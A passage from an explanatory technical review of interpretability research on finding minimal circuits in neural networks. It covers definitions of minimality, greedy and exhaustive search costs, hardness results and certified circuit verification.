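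For these reasons, they describe the circuit as a sparse account of one route, from the subject through one head to the verb, rather than as the complete agreement mechanism. They also say that it may not be the smallest or best-performing circuit, and that their method relied on manual analysis and would need more work before others could apply it to new tasks.

### Other sentences

Yao and colleagues then tested the same 19 components on sentences they hadn't used in the search. The last row of the table shows the results for 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with opposite-number versions written by hand.

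| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked on words outside the original vocabulary. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verb pairs. It stayed between 81% and 88% when the sentences included adjectives, an opening phrase or a longer distractor.

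The circuit failed most clearly when an adverb was added before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and on average the patched model still slightly preferred the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight later neurons may work only when the prediction comes straight after a noun phrase. If so, the model must use other components to choose the verb after an adverb, and a search on the original sentences would not be expected to find them.

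A second weakness appeared when they patched the circuit with activations from a different type of sentence. Activations from sentences without a distractor moved the score only 53–59% of the way in the other types. Patching in the opposite direction moved it 85–93% of the way.

### How the circuit shrank during training

Yao and colleagues also had saved copies of pythia-1b from different points in its training. To compare them, they used a simpler measure, k50, which applies only to neurons at the subject. They ranked these neurons by RelP score and looked for the shortest list, starting from the top, that was at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient:

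k50 = the smallest k for which min(necessity, sufficiency) of the top k neurons is at least 50%

Testing every k would have taken too much compute, so they tested powers of two and interpolated between them. The values are therefore estimates. The table also shows the most important attention head at each step and the lower of that head's necessity and sufficiency scores.

| Training step | k50 | Leading head |
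|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 (49%) |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 (51%) |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 (43%) |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 (41%) |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 (55%) |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 (67%) |

The model had already learned the task by step 2,000, when it chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. So the number of neurons needed fell about eighteenfold without any gain in accuracy. The main route moved to a different head, but many of the same neurons remained important. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were in the final set.

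The same thing generally happened in pythia-410m, a smaller model that researchers had trained ten times from different random starting points. In the eight runs without training problems, k50 fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The other two runs had sudden jumps in training loss, and k50 rose again at those points. In one of them, the last two sets measured, of 12 and 30 neurons, had none in common, although the model could still do the task.

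Some of the apparent shrinkage could come from the method, because k50 depends on how well RelP ranks the neurons. If the ranking is less accurate early in training, k50 will be larger then even if a small set of neurons would suffice. The trend also depends on the threshold. At 70% instead of 50%, the number of neurons needed in pythia-1b rose again at the end of training, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the final model's reliance on neurons at the prediction position.

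An earlier paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), tracked Pythia models' circuits for four tasks, including subject–verb agreement, over the course of training and found no clear pattern in their size. But its components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A block counts as one component whether the model relies on 500 of its neurons or five, so the
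 paper couldn't have detected this kind of shrinkage.

### How common such small sets are

Agreement is a favourable case, since researchers chose it partly because its rule is simple. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing the behaviours first. They took ten million pieces of text and used gradients to find the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the prediction of the next token. They then grouped neurons that often appeared together into "communities" of up to 128.

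To test a community on new text, they ablated neurons in some or all of the layers it spans and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. A community explained a prompt if it met three conditions in the same layers:

- Ablating the community gave a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Ablating the other neurons gave at most 0.2.
- Ablating the community and the other neurons together gave at least 0.7.

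A few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts stayed on in the last two tests.

| Requirement | Share of new prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |

These are partial explanations, because the rest of the network runs normally. Some matches also arise by chance. In a smaller run, communities with shuffled neurons explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for real communities. Grammar communities made up only 2.9% of the classified communities but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained.

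Small sets may be more common than these figures indicate. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt, so their method would miss neurons like the ten at the subject in pythia-1b. It can also fail to group neurons that work together. But some behaviours do seem to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

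One of the communities also shows how much a pruning rule can affect a circuit's size. Its six neurons promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". With all the other neurons in their layers ablated, except for the few that always stay on, the six gave an average divergence of 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so every neuron would look dispensable in a leave-one-out test. Two of the six were enough for a divergence of 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

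## What counts as a minimal circuit

Whether a set such as the six vowel neurons in Llama counts as minimal depends on which removals a researcher tries. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four strengths of minimality, the weakest of which comes from Adolfi and colleagues.

### Four definitions

All four depend on a faithfulness test that each circuit either passes or fails, so changing the tolerance or the replacement values can change which circuits are minimal. A circuit that passes the test is:

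- **quasi-minimal** if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail
- **locally minimal** if removing any single component makes it fail
- **subset-minimal** if removing any group of one or more components makes it fail
- **cardinally minimal** if no passing circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components

Each definition implies the ones above it if the empty circuit fails. Only cardinal minimality compares the circuit with circuits that aren't subsets of it. Adolfi and colleagues use "minimal" to mean subset-minimal and "minimum" to mean cardinally minimal.

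Quasi-minimality is a very weak property. A whole network has it if even one of its components is necessary. The six vowel neurons still lack it if the test accepts any divergence below 0.1, because the circuit passes that test after any one of them is removed.

### A network with six nodes

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Its nodes compute:

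- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The network's output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, and the output is always x2.

Removing a node sets it to 0, which has the same effect as leaving it out of the XOR. A circuit passes if it outputs x2 for all four input combinations.

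| Circuit | Output | What can go | Strongest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 to v6 | x2 | v6, or a cancelling pair | Quasi-minimal |
| v1 to v5 | x2 | A cancelling pair, but no single node | Locally minimal |
| v1, v2, v3 | x2 | v2 and v3 together, but no single node | Locally minimal |
| v2, v4 | x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 | Nothing | Subset-minimal |
| v1 | x2 | Nothing | Cardinally minimal |

Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v1 to v5 as their example of quasi-minimality. It is quasi-minimal, because removing v1 leaves only the two cancelling pairs and the output becomes 0. It is also locally minimal, contrary to their claim that it meets no stricter definition. Removing v2 leaves v3 uncancelled, so the output becomes x1 ⊕ x2. Removing v4 leaves v5 uncancelled, so the output becomes x1. By symmetry, removing v3 or v5 also changes the output. Only circuits that contain the idle node v6, such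 as the full network, are quasi-minimal without being locally minimal.

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 fails if any single node is removed. Removing v1 gives 0, and removing either v2 or v3 gives x1 ⊕ x2. However, the circuit isn't subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which passes. The circuit of v2 and v4 is subset-minimal because neither node passes alone (v2 outputs x1, and v4 outputs x1 ⊕ x2). But it is twice the size of the smallest circuit, v1. These two circuits share no nodes, so pruning can't turn one into the other.

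Backward elimination does badly here because it can delete only v6 from the full network, and it then stops with five nodes. The order in which it tries the nodes makes no difference. Forward selection finds v1 at its first step.

### What each search guarantees

A single backward pass, which tries removing each neuron once, can leave a circuit with neurons it doesn't need. Suppose neurons a and b each add 1 to the score and c subtracts 1, so the full model scores 1, and a circuit passes if it scores at least 0.9. If the pass tries a, then b, then c, it keeps a and b because removing either one drops the score to 0, and then it removes c. The remaining circuit scores 2, so either a or b could now be removed and the circuit would still pass.

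| Neuron tested | What would remain | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 0 | Keep a |
| b | a, c | 0 | Keep b |
| c | a, b | 2 | Delete c |

The pass ends with a and b, but either one could now be removed, because the other would still score 1. The final circuit therefore isn't even quasi-minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove only that a single pass "visits" a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Because the empty circuit fails, the search has to keep a component at some point, and the circuit at that point is quasi-minimal. In this example, it was the full set of three, when the search kept a.

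A second pass would delete a and keep b. Repeating passes until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, because the last pass tests every remaining component against the same circuit. Top-k selection guarantees none of the four properties, because it never tests the effect of removing a component.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which deletes one connection at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding minimal ones. They think this helps explain why circuits from such searches often contain unnecessary parts.

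Repeated passes can also stop far from the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network whose input x lies between 0 and 1. One node passes on x, another adds a second copy of x, and a third subtracts that copy, so the output is x. Removing any one of the three changes the output, even though the cancelling pair can be removed together without changing it. A network can have any number of these pairs, and with 50 of them, greedy removal would keep all 101 nodes when one would be enough.

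### When one pass is enough

The guarantee is much stronger if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. A single backward pass then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose the pass ends with circuit C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes.
2. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′. The search kept c when it tested it, so the circuit at that point must have failed without c.
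3. That circuit contained all of C, because the search only ever deletes components. Even without c, it contained all of C′.
4. Since C′ passes and the test is monotonic, every circuit that contains C′ must pass. This contradicts step 2.

Under a monotonic test, local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. If a circuit still passes with a group of components removed, it also passes with only one of them removed, because adding the others back can't make it fail.

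Even with a monotonic test, greedy search may not find the smallest circuit. In the earlier example, where either a alone or b and c together were enough, adding neurons never made a circuit fail, but a search that deleted a first still ended with b and c. Finding a cardinally minimal circuit takes a different kind of search, such as the hitting-set method that Hadad and colleagues also propose.

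### Why ordinary tests aren't monotonic

In the XOR network, v1 passes alone, but v1 and v2 together fail. The same happens with any ordinary score if a component works against the behaviour. In the example with a, b and c, neuron b passes alone with a score of 1, but b and c together score 0.

Language models contain many components that lower a circuit's score when added to it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, they found about two dozen attention heads, which they call brakes, that push against whichever label appeared most recently. Ablating these heads nearly tripled the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A circuit without the brakes could therefore pass a test that requires most of the model's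 margin, then fail once they were added. But the brakes are useful, because without them the model is biased towards the most recent label.

Setting an upper limit on the score doesn't make the test monotonic, because adding a helpful component can push a passing circuit over the limit. KL divergence isn't monotonic either, because adding only one of two components whose effects cancel can move the circuit's output away from the full model's.

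Hadad and colleagues describe a test that is monotonic under certain conditions. It uses one range of inputs for running the circuit and another for producing the replacement activations. A circuit passes if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's for every input in the first range, combined with every set of replacements from the second. Verification software certifies this for the whole continuous range instead of checking a sample. The test is monotonic if:

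- the second range includes all of the first
- any mixture of activations from different inputs in the second range is one that some single input in that range could produce

If a circuit passes, it still passes after a researcher adds a component c. Component c now computes its own value, while the components still outside the circuit keep their replacement values. The smaller circuit has already passed with c's value and those same values as its replacements, so the larger circuit can't produce any output that the smaller one didn't.

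The condition on mixtures is demanding. The XOR network doesn't meet it because nodes v2 and v3 are always equal, so no input can make one of them 0 and the other 1. If the removed nodes take their values from another input instead of being set to 0, node v1 still passes alone, because the other five nodes cancel on any input. But v1 and v2 together fail, because v2 and v3 can now come from inputs with different values of x1.

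Allowing every mixture of replacements would make the test monotonic, but leaving out any node from v1 to v5 could then flip the output. Only the circuit of v1 to v5 and the full network would pass, so the smallest circuit would have five nodes instead of one. Many neurons in trained networks probably vary together in a similar way, so a researcher may have to choose between a test that might not be monotonic and one that requires the circuit to work on combinations of values the network never produces.

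### The minimality test for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used "minimal" in another sense when they tested their 26 attention heads. They wanted to show that each head mattered, even if others could take over its job. For each head v, they looked for a set K of other heads in the circuit that gave a high value of

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. Removing K first can expose a head whose contribution others would otherwise replace. The table gives three of their results, with layers and heads numbered from 0. The last column compares the change with the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

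| Head v | Set K | F without K | F without K and v | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 5 (detects the repeated name) | The three other heads of its class | 2.12 | 0.97 | −32% |
| Layer 10, head 7 (negative name mover) | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | +26% |
| Layer 9, head 0 (backup name mover) | All other name movers, including backups and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −1% |

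Every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1%. The effect can be positive or negative, so heads that work against the right answer also count. Even one of the three regular name movers, head 6 in layer 9, met this threshold because removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The freedom to choose K makes the test much easier to pass. Each head has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets, and only one has to work. Wang and colleagues didn't search them all. For most heads they used the head's own class, which is sensible, but some heads needed a more carefully chosen set. A pass shows only that the head can affect the score in some damaged version of the circuit. For head 0 in layer 9, that version had already lost 87% of the model's logit difference. A useful check would be to count how many heads outside the circuit could also reach 1% with the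 same freedom.

A circuit can pass Wang and colleagues' test without meeting any of the four definitions. Suppose it consists of two identical halves, either of which can do the task alone. The circuit still works after any single component is removed, so it isn't even quasi-minimal. Yet every component passes the test if K is the other half. The test is designed to allow this redundancy, because a complete circuit must include both halves.

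"Interpretability in the Wild" compares its 26-head IOI circuit with a simpler one that has no negative or backup name movers and fewer heads for detecting the repeated name. The simpler circuit's 13 heads all come from the original 26. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's gap is 0.46. Both circuits pass a test that accepts a gap of up to 0.5, so the set of 26 isn't subset-minimal under that test.

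*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a later study of how Llama-7B tracks entities in a text, used the minimality criterion as a pruning rule. It started with 90 heads found by path patching and discarded those with a minimality score below 1%. The remaining 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy. Checking this was important because the small effects of the 18 discarded heads could add up.

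Mueller and colleagues note that earlier minimality tests of this kind require manual analysis of the circuit. Their benchmark avoids this by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes, but they describe the resulting scores as mainly useful for comparing methods. A good score doesn't show that a particular circuit is minimal in any of the four senses.

### Counting components

The number of components is the simplest measure of a circuit's size, but it depends on what counts as one component. The IOI circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position. The total of 26 also depends on a cutoff, because they chose the eight backup name movers from heads with an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

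Even "neuron" has more than one meaning. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, lets users define an MLP block's neurons as either the numbers in its output or its hidden units, which are typically four times as numerous. GPT-2 small has 9,216 MLP neurons under the first definition and 36,864 under the second. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single number in any of the network's internal vectors. A circuit of "200 neurons" could therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

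The benchmark's own measure of size, which counts a whole component as all its outgoing connections and a neuron as a fraction of them, is:

size(C) = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u)

The sum runs over the circuit's connections, and u is the component that each one comes from.

Counting a component as all of its outgoing connections puts circuit sizes on one scale, but it makes a head's size depend on its layer. The usual count of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small treats each head as having three separate inputs. Under this count, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing connections, while one in the last layer has only two, to that layer's MLP block and to the output. A circuit of ten first-layer heads is therefore about 200 times larger than a circuit of ten last-layer heads. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits of whole components scored poorly on their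 benchmark, probably because each component brings in so many connections.

Circuit sizes given as percentages are hard to compare across models, because models differ in how many connections they have. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for their copying task used 30.9% of the connections in Pythia-70m but only 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b. The share didn't fall steadily with model size. It was 4.4% in Pythia-410m and 9.1% in the larger Pythia-1b. One likely reason is that Pythia-1b has only 128 attention heads, compared with 384 in Pythia-410m, so it has far fewer connections.

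## The cost of greedy and exhaustive search

The number of evaluations needed to reach minimality differs enormously among its four kinds. An evaluation is one run of the faithfulness test on one candidate circuit over the whole dataset.

### Counting evaluations

For a network with n components, the counts are as follows.

- **Every subset:** 2ⁿ, because each component is either in or out.
- **One backward pass:** n, one for each attempted deletion.
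- **Repeated backward passes:** up to n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2, which happens if each pass deletes only one component.
- **Forward selection of k components:** n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1), or about kn when k is small.
- **Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit:** about log₂ n.

The table applies these formulas to pythia-1b's 131,072 MLP neurons at one token position. All its figures are calculated, not measured. The times assume one second per evaluation, roughly the speed of Yao and colleagues' tests.

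| Search | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 17 | 17 seconds |
| One backward pass | 131,072 | 36 hours |
| Forward selection of 18 neurons | 2.4 million | 27 days |
| Repeated backward passes, worst case | 8.6 billion | 272 years |
| Every set of 18 neurons | 2 × 10⁷⁶ | 6 × 10⁶⁸ years |
| Every subset | 4 × 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶ | about 10³⁹⁴⁴⁹ years |

Searching two token positions together would double the number of components. Binary search would then need one more evaluation, and a single backward pass over the components would need twice as many evaluations. The number of subsets in an exhaustive search would be squared.

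Preselecting candidates greatly reduces the number of subsets to test. The 21 candidates that Yao and colleagues pruned have 2,097,152 subsets, which would take about 24 days to test at one second each. Only 1,330 of those subsets contain exactly 18 neurons. Testing all of them would take about 22 minutes and would show whether greedy removal had kept the best 18 of the 21, though it would not cover neurons that the preselection had missed.

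### Why a clever exact method is unlikely

Given these counts, brute force is too slow. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network unless some standard conjectures in computer science are false.

In their circuit patching problem, an algorithm must find at most k neurons that, when patched from the run on an input y, make the network output M(y) on every x in a set X. If no such neurons exist, it must report that.

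This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here, the check is to patch the proposed neurons and run the network on each x. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for circuit patching would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them, including many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of work have found none.

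The proof translates a known hard problem about graphs, called dominating set. Suppose a planner wants to put fire stations in at most k towns so that every town either has a station or is next to a town that has one. Adolfi and colleagues build a network that encodes the map:

1. Each town has a neuron that is 1 on input x and 0 on input y.
2. Each town also has an AND neuron, which is 1 only if the neurons for that town and all its neighbours are 1.
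3. The network outputs 1 only if every AND neuron is 0.

The output is 0 on x and 1 on y. To get a 1 on x, a researcher has to patch a 0 into at least one input of every AND neuron, which means choosing at least one neuron from every town's neighbourhood. Patching an AND neuron directly covers only one town, so it's never better than patching that town's own neuron. The smallest patched circuit is therefore the smallest set of fire stations, and anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could also find the smallest set of stations quickly.

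Exhaustive search can be impractical even for the small circuits that researchers want. Trying every set of k neurons takes about nᵏ/k! evaluations, so the power of n rises with k. For 18 neurons in pythia-1b, that is about 2 × 10⁷⁶ evaluations, whereas an algorithm that took 2ᵏ · n steps would need about 34 billion steps. But circuit patching is W[2]-hard with respect to k, which means that no algorithm can keep the power of n fixed as k grows, unless another standard conjecture is false. This is true even if the network has few layers, few outputs, and small weights and biases.

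The problem is also inapproximable, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed multiple of the smallest size, however large the multiple. Under similar assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast randomized algorithms that are right with high probability, and fast algorithms that are right on all but a few networks.

### Requiring faithfulness on all inputs

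In an experiment, X is a dataset. Checking the stronger claim that a circuit works on every possible input can be infeasible even for one candidate, since a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ input combinations.

Adolfi and colleagues show that the all-inputs version of circuit patching is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. They also show that it belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" and is widely believed to be larger than NP. They prove that a closely related problem, finding a small circuit that works with all the other neurons removed, is among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ, but they leave open whether circuit patching is too.

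A researcher can translate the dataset version into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Good general-purpose solvers exist for such problems, although they can be slow in the worst case. The all-inputs version has no comparable shortcut. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain why some circuits match the model on a dataset but fail on other inputs.

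*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of the gap between reproducing a model's predictions on a sample and reproducing them on every possible input, although it involves removing inputs, not neurons. A classifier of handwritten digits reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could compare the regions defined by its branches instead of running every input. Trained neural networks don't usually have a structure that makes this possible.

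### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

A quasi-minimal circuit, which needs only one component whose removal makes it fail, is much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues give a method for circuit patching that first orders the neurons, for example by attribution score, and then considers only the sets made of the first i neurons in that order.

1. Mark the empty set as failing and the full set as passing. With nothing patched, the network gives its usual output on x, which has to differ from M(y) for at least one x. With everything patched, it simply repeats the run on y.
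2. Test the set halfway between the largest marked failure and the smallest marked pass.
3. If it passes, make it the new smallest pass. If it fails, make it the new largest failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two sets differ by one neuron. Return the passing set, with that neuron as its breaking point.

Suppose a network has eight neurons, and patching succeeds only when it includes both neurons 2 and 5. The search tests the first four neurons, which fail, then the first six, which pass, and then the first five, which also pass. It stops after three evaluations with a circuit of five neurons. Neuron 5 is the breaking point, but neurons 1, 3 and 4 are unnecessary. If the order had started with 2 and 5, the circuit would have contained only those two.

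The search takes very little compute, but its result depends heavily on how the neurons are ordered. A good gradient ranking could make it useful. The search can also miss a smaller passing set if the test isn't monotonic. For example, if the first three neurons pass but the first four fail, the search discards all smaller sets when it tests the first four, so it never tests the first three.

Hadad and colleagues use a version that starts with the full network and deletes components from the front of the order. In their experiments with image classifiers, it took the least time but produced larger circuits than a full backward pass did.

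### Whether worst-case results describe trained networks

Hardness proofs concern the worst possible networks, and trained networks may have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues designed the network that encodes the fire-station problem by hand, out of logic gates, and training might never produce anything like it. A trained network could, for instance, contain many copies of a mechanism, so that a search would soon find one.

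Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could, in principle, have structure that makes circuits easier to find. But they argue that researchers know too little about these networks to assume so, and should first ask what can be solved without that assumption. They also see evidence against such structure so far, because existing searches often disagree with one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts. If helpful structure does exist, researchers would still have to describe it before they could design an algorithm that reliably exploits it. Many copies of a mechanism would also create a new problem, because each copy would be a competing explanation.

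The argument from experiments is the weakest part of this reply. Searches can give different results because they use different replacement values, scores or thresholds, which doesn't show that the underlying problem is computationally hard. The proofs also cover only exact matches, and Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of approximate outputs for future work.

Even if most trained networks are easy to search, a greedy search doesn't show whether a particular network is one of them. A researcher who claims to have found the smallest circuit therefore needs evidence from that network, such as an exhaustive search or a proof that no smaller circuit passes the faithfulness test.

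### When greedy selection has a guarantee

The 63% guarantee for forward selection applies to scores with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodular. If A and B are sets of neurons, B contains all of A, and neuron v is in neither, then

f(A with v) − f(A) ≥ f(B with v) − f(B)

Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that k steps of forward selection reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best score possible with k neurons under three conditions: the empty circuit scores 0, adding neurons never lowers the score, and a neuron never adds more to the score of a larger circuit than it would have added to that of a smaller one inside it.

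Suppose the best 18 neurons score V and the current circuit scores s. Adding all 18 to the current circuit would raise its score to at least V. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each neuron alone sum to at least V − s, so at least one neuron gains (V − s)/18 or more. Forward selection adds the neuron with the largest gain, so each step closes at least one-eighteenth of the remaining gap to V. After 18 steps, at most (17/18)¹⁸, or 36%, of the original gap is left.

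The guarantee applies to the score at a given circuit size, while a search for a minimal circuit fixes the score and tries to reduce the size. A more general version covers this case by guaranteeing that, after p steps, forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−p/k) of the best score for k neurons. To guarantee 90% of the best score for 18 neurons, it would have to select 42.

Neurons that are needed together break the condition, as b and c did in the earlier example, where the greedy pair scored half as much as the best pair. If neuron a had scored 0.05 instead of 0.5, the greedy pair would have reached 5% of the best score. Greedy search cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the best score in such cases.

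A small departure from diminishing returns weakens the guarantee gradually. Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization*, studied which kinds of input, such as text or sound, to give a classifier. They allowed an input to gain up to ε more when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller one. Greedy selection of k inputs then reaches at least

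(1 − 1/e) × best score − kε

The same reasoning applies to neurons, but with 18 neurons and a best score of 1, this lower limit falls to zero once ε reaches 0.035, so even weak cooperation between neurons can make the guarantee useless.

A measure from Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, a study of simulated nervous systems, can show whether a particular pair breaks the condition. D is the damage to the behaviour, measured as the drop in its score, after the neurons in brackets have been removed:

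γ = D(neither) + D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j)

If i and j are substitutes, removing both does more damage than the two separate removals combined, and γ is positive. If they are needed together, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, and γ is negative. Diminishing returns hold only if γ is never negative.

One of the simulations models how a fruit fly walks. Its published circuit keeps the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which connect other neurons to one another. The damage was 0.017 with all three interneurons and 0.912 whenever one or more were removed. For each pair, γ is therefore 0.017 + 0.912 − 0.912 − 0.912, or about −0.9. Forward selection would do badly here, because adding only one or two interneurons to the other 145 neurons doesn't improve the score.

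Such pairs are easy to miss. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested 24 random pairs in the walking model, and γ was exactly zero for all of them. Checking every pair of neurons in a model the size of pythia-1b would take billions of evaluations.

### A lower bound from blocking sets

Greedy search finds a working circuit, whose size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues propose a method for finding a lower limit. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every passing circuit must contain at least one. If deleting a group from the full network makes it fail a monotonic test, every smaller circuit that lacks the whole group also fails, so the group is a blocking set.

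1. Delete each component from the full network on its own. If the test fails, that component is a blocking set.
2. Find the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set found so far. This is called a minimum hitting set.
3. Run the faithfulness test on the hitting set. If it passes, it is a smallest possible circuit, and the search stops.
4. If it fails, repeat the procedure with pairs, then triples and so on, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set.

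The method solves the earlier example in which either a alone or b and c together were enough. No single deletion makes the network fail, but deleting a together with either b or c does. The smallest set that hits both of these blocking pairs is a alone, which passes. Unlike backward elimination, the method gives this result whatever the order of testing.

If the search stops early, the size of the minimum hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because that circuit has to hit the same blocking sets and perhaps others. A greedy circuit that matches this bound is as small as possible. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, though existing solvers often manage it. Finding the blocking sets is the greater obstacle for a large model, because a network with 131,072 neurons has 8.6 billion pairs and nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ triples.

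### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small image networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others.

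The first experiment compared two single backward passes that differed only in the faithfulness test. Both replaced removed components with zeros. The sampled test compared the circuit with the full model on three images. The certified test used verification software to prove that the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full model's for every image in a small region around those three. For MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and the correct digit's logit had to stay within 2 of the full model's.

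The table shows averages over at least 100 searches per network. "Robust" is the share of circuits from the sampled search that later passed the certified test. All circuits from the certified search passed it by construction.

| Network | Components | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: time | Certified: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
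| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

For MNIST, certification took about 2,000 times as long as sampled search and added roughly three neurons to the circuit. Image changes too small for most people to notice could make four-fifths of the sampled circuits fail. A few extra components prevented this, so the sampled searches seem to have deleted neurons that the circuits needed for images slightly different from the tested ones.

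The extra size of certified circuits depends on how much the certificate has to cover. When Hadad and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by up to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so close to the whole network that they no longer explain much. None of the sampled circuits were robust to these changes.

MNIST circuits certified against a continuous range of replacement values averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits from a search that used zeros and 19.2 for those from a search that used averages. A stronger guarantee therefore doesn't always require a larger circuit. The search with zeros may have kept some neurons only to compensate for an unrealistic replacement.

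The hitting-set experiment used 50 MNIST images, blocking sets of up to three neurons, and a test that certified the inputs and the replacement values together. The greedy circuits were never smaller than the lower bound, and in some runs they matched it. Some hitting sets also passed the test, which proves they are minimal if the test is monotonic. The hitting-set method was the slowest of those compared.

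These networks are tiny compared with language models. The certified MNIST search averaged about 20 seconds per deletion. At that speed, one backward pass through pythia-1b's neurons at a single position would take a month, and verifying a model of that size would be much harder. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools are limited for state-of-the-art models.

### How close greedy search comes to the optimum

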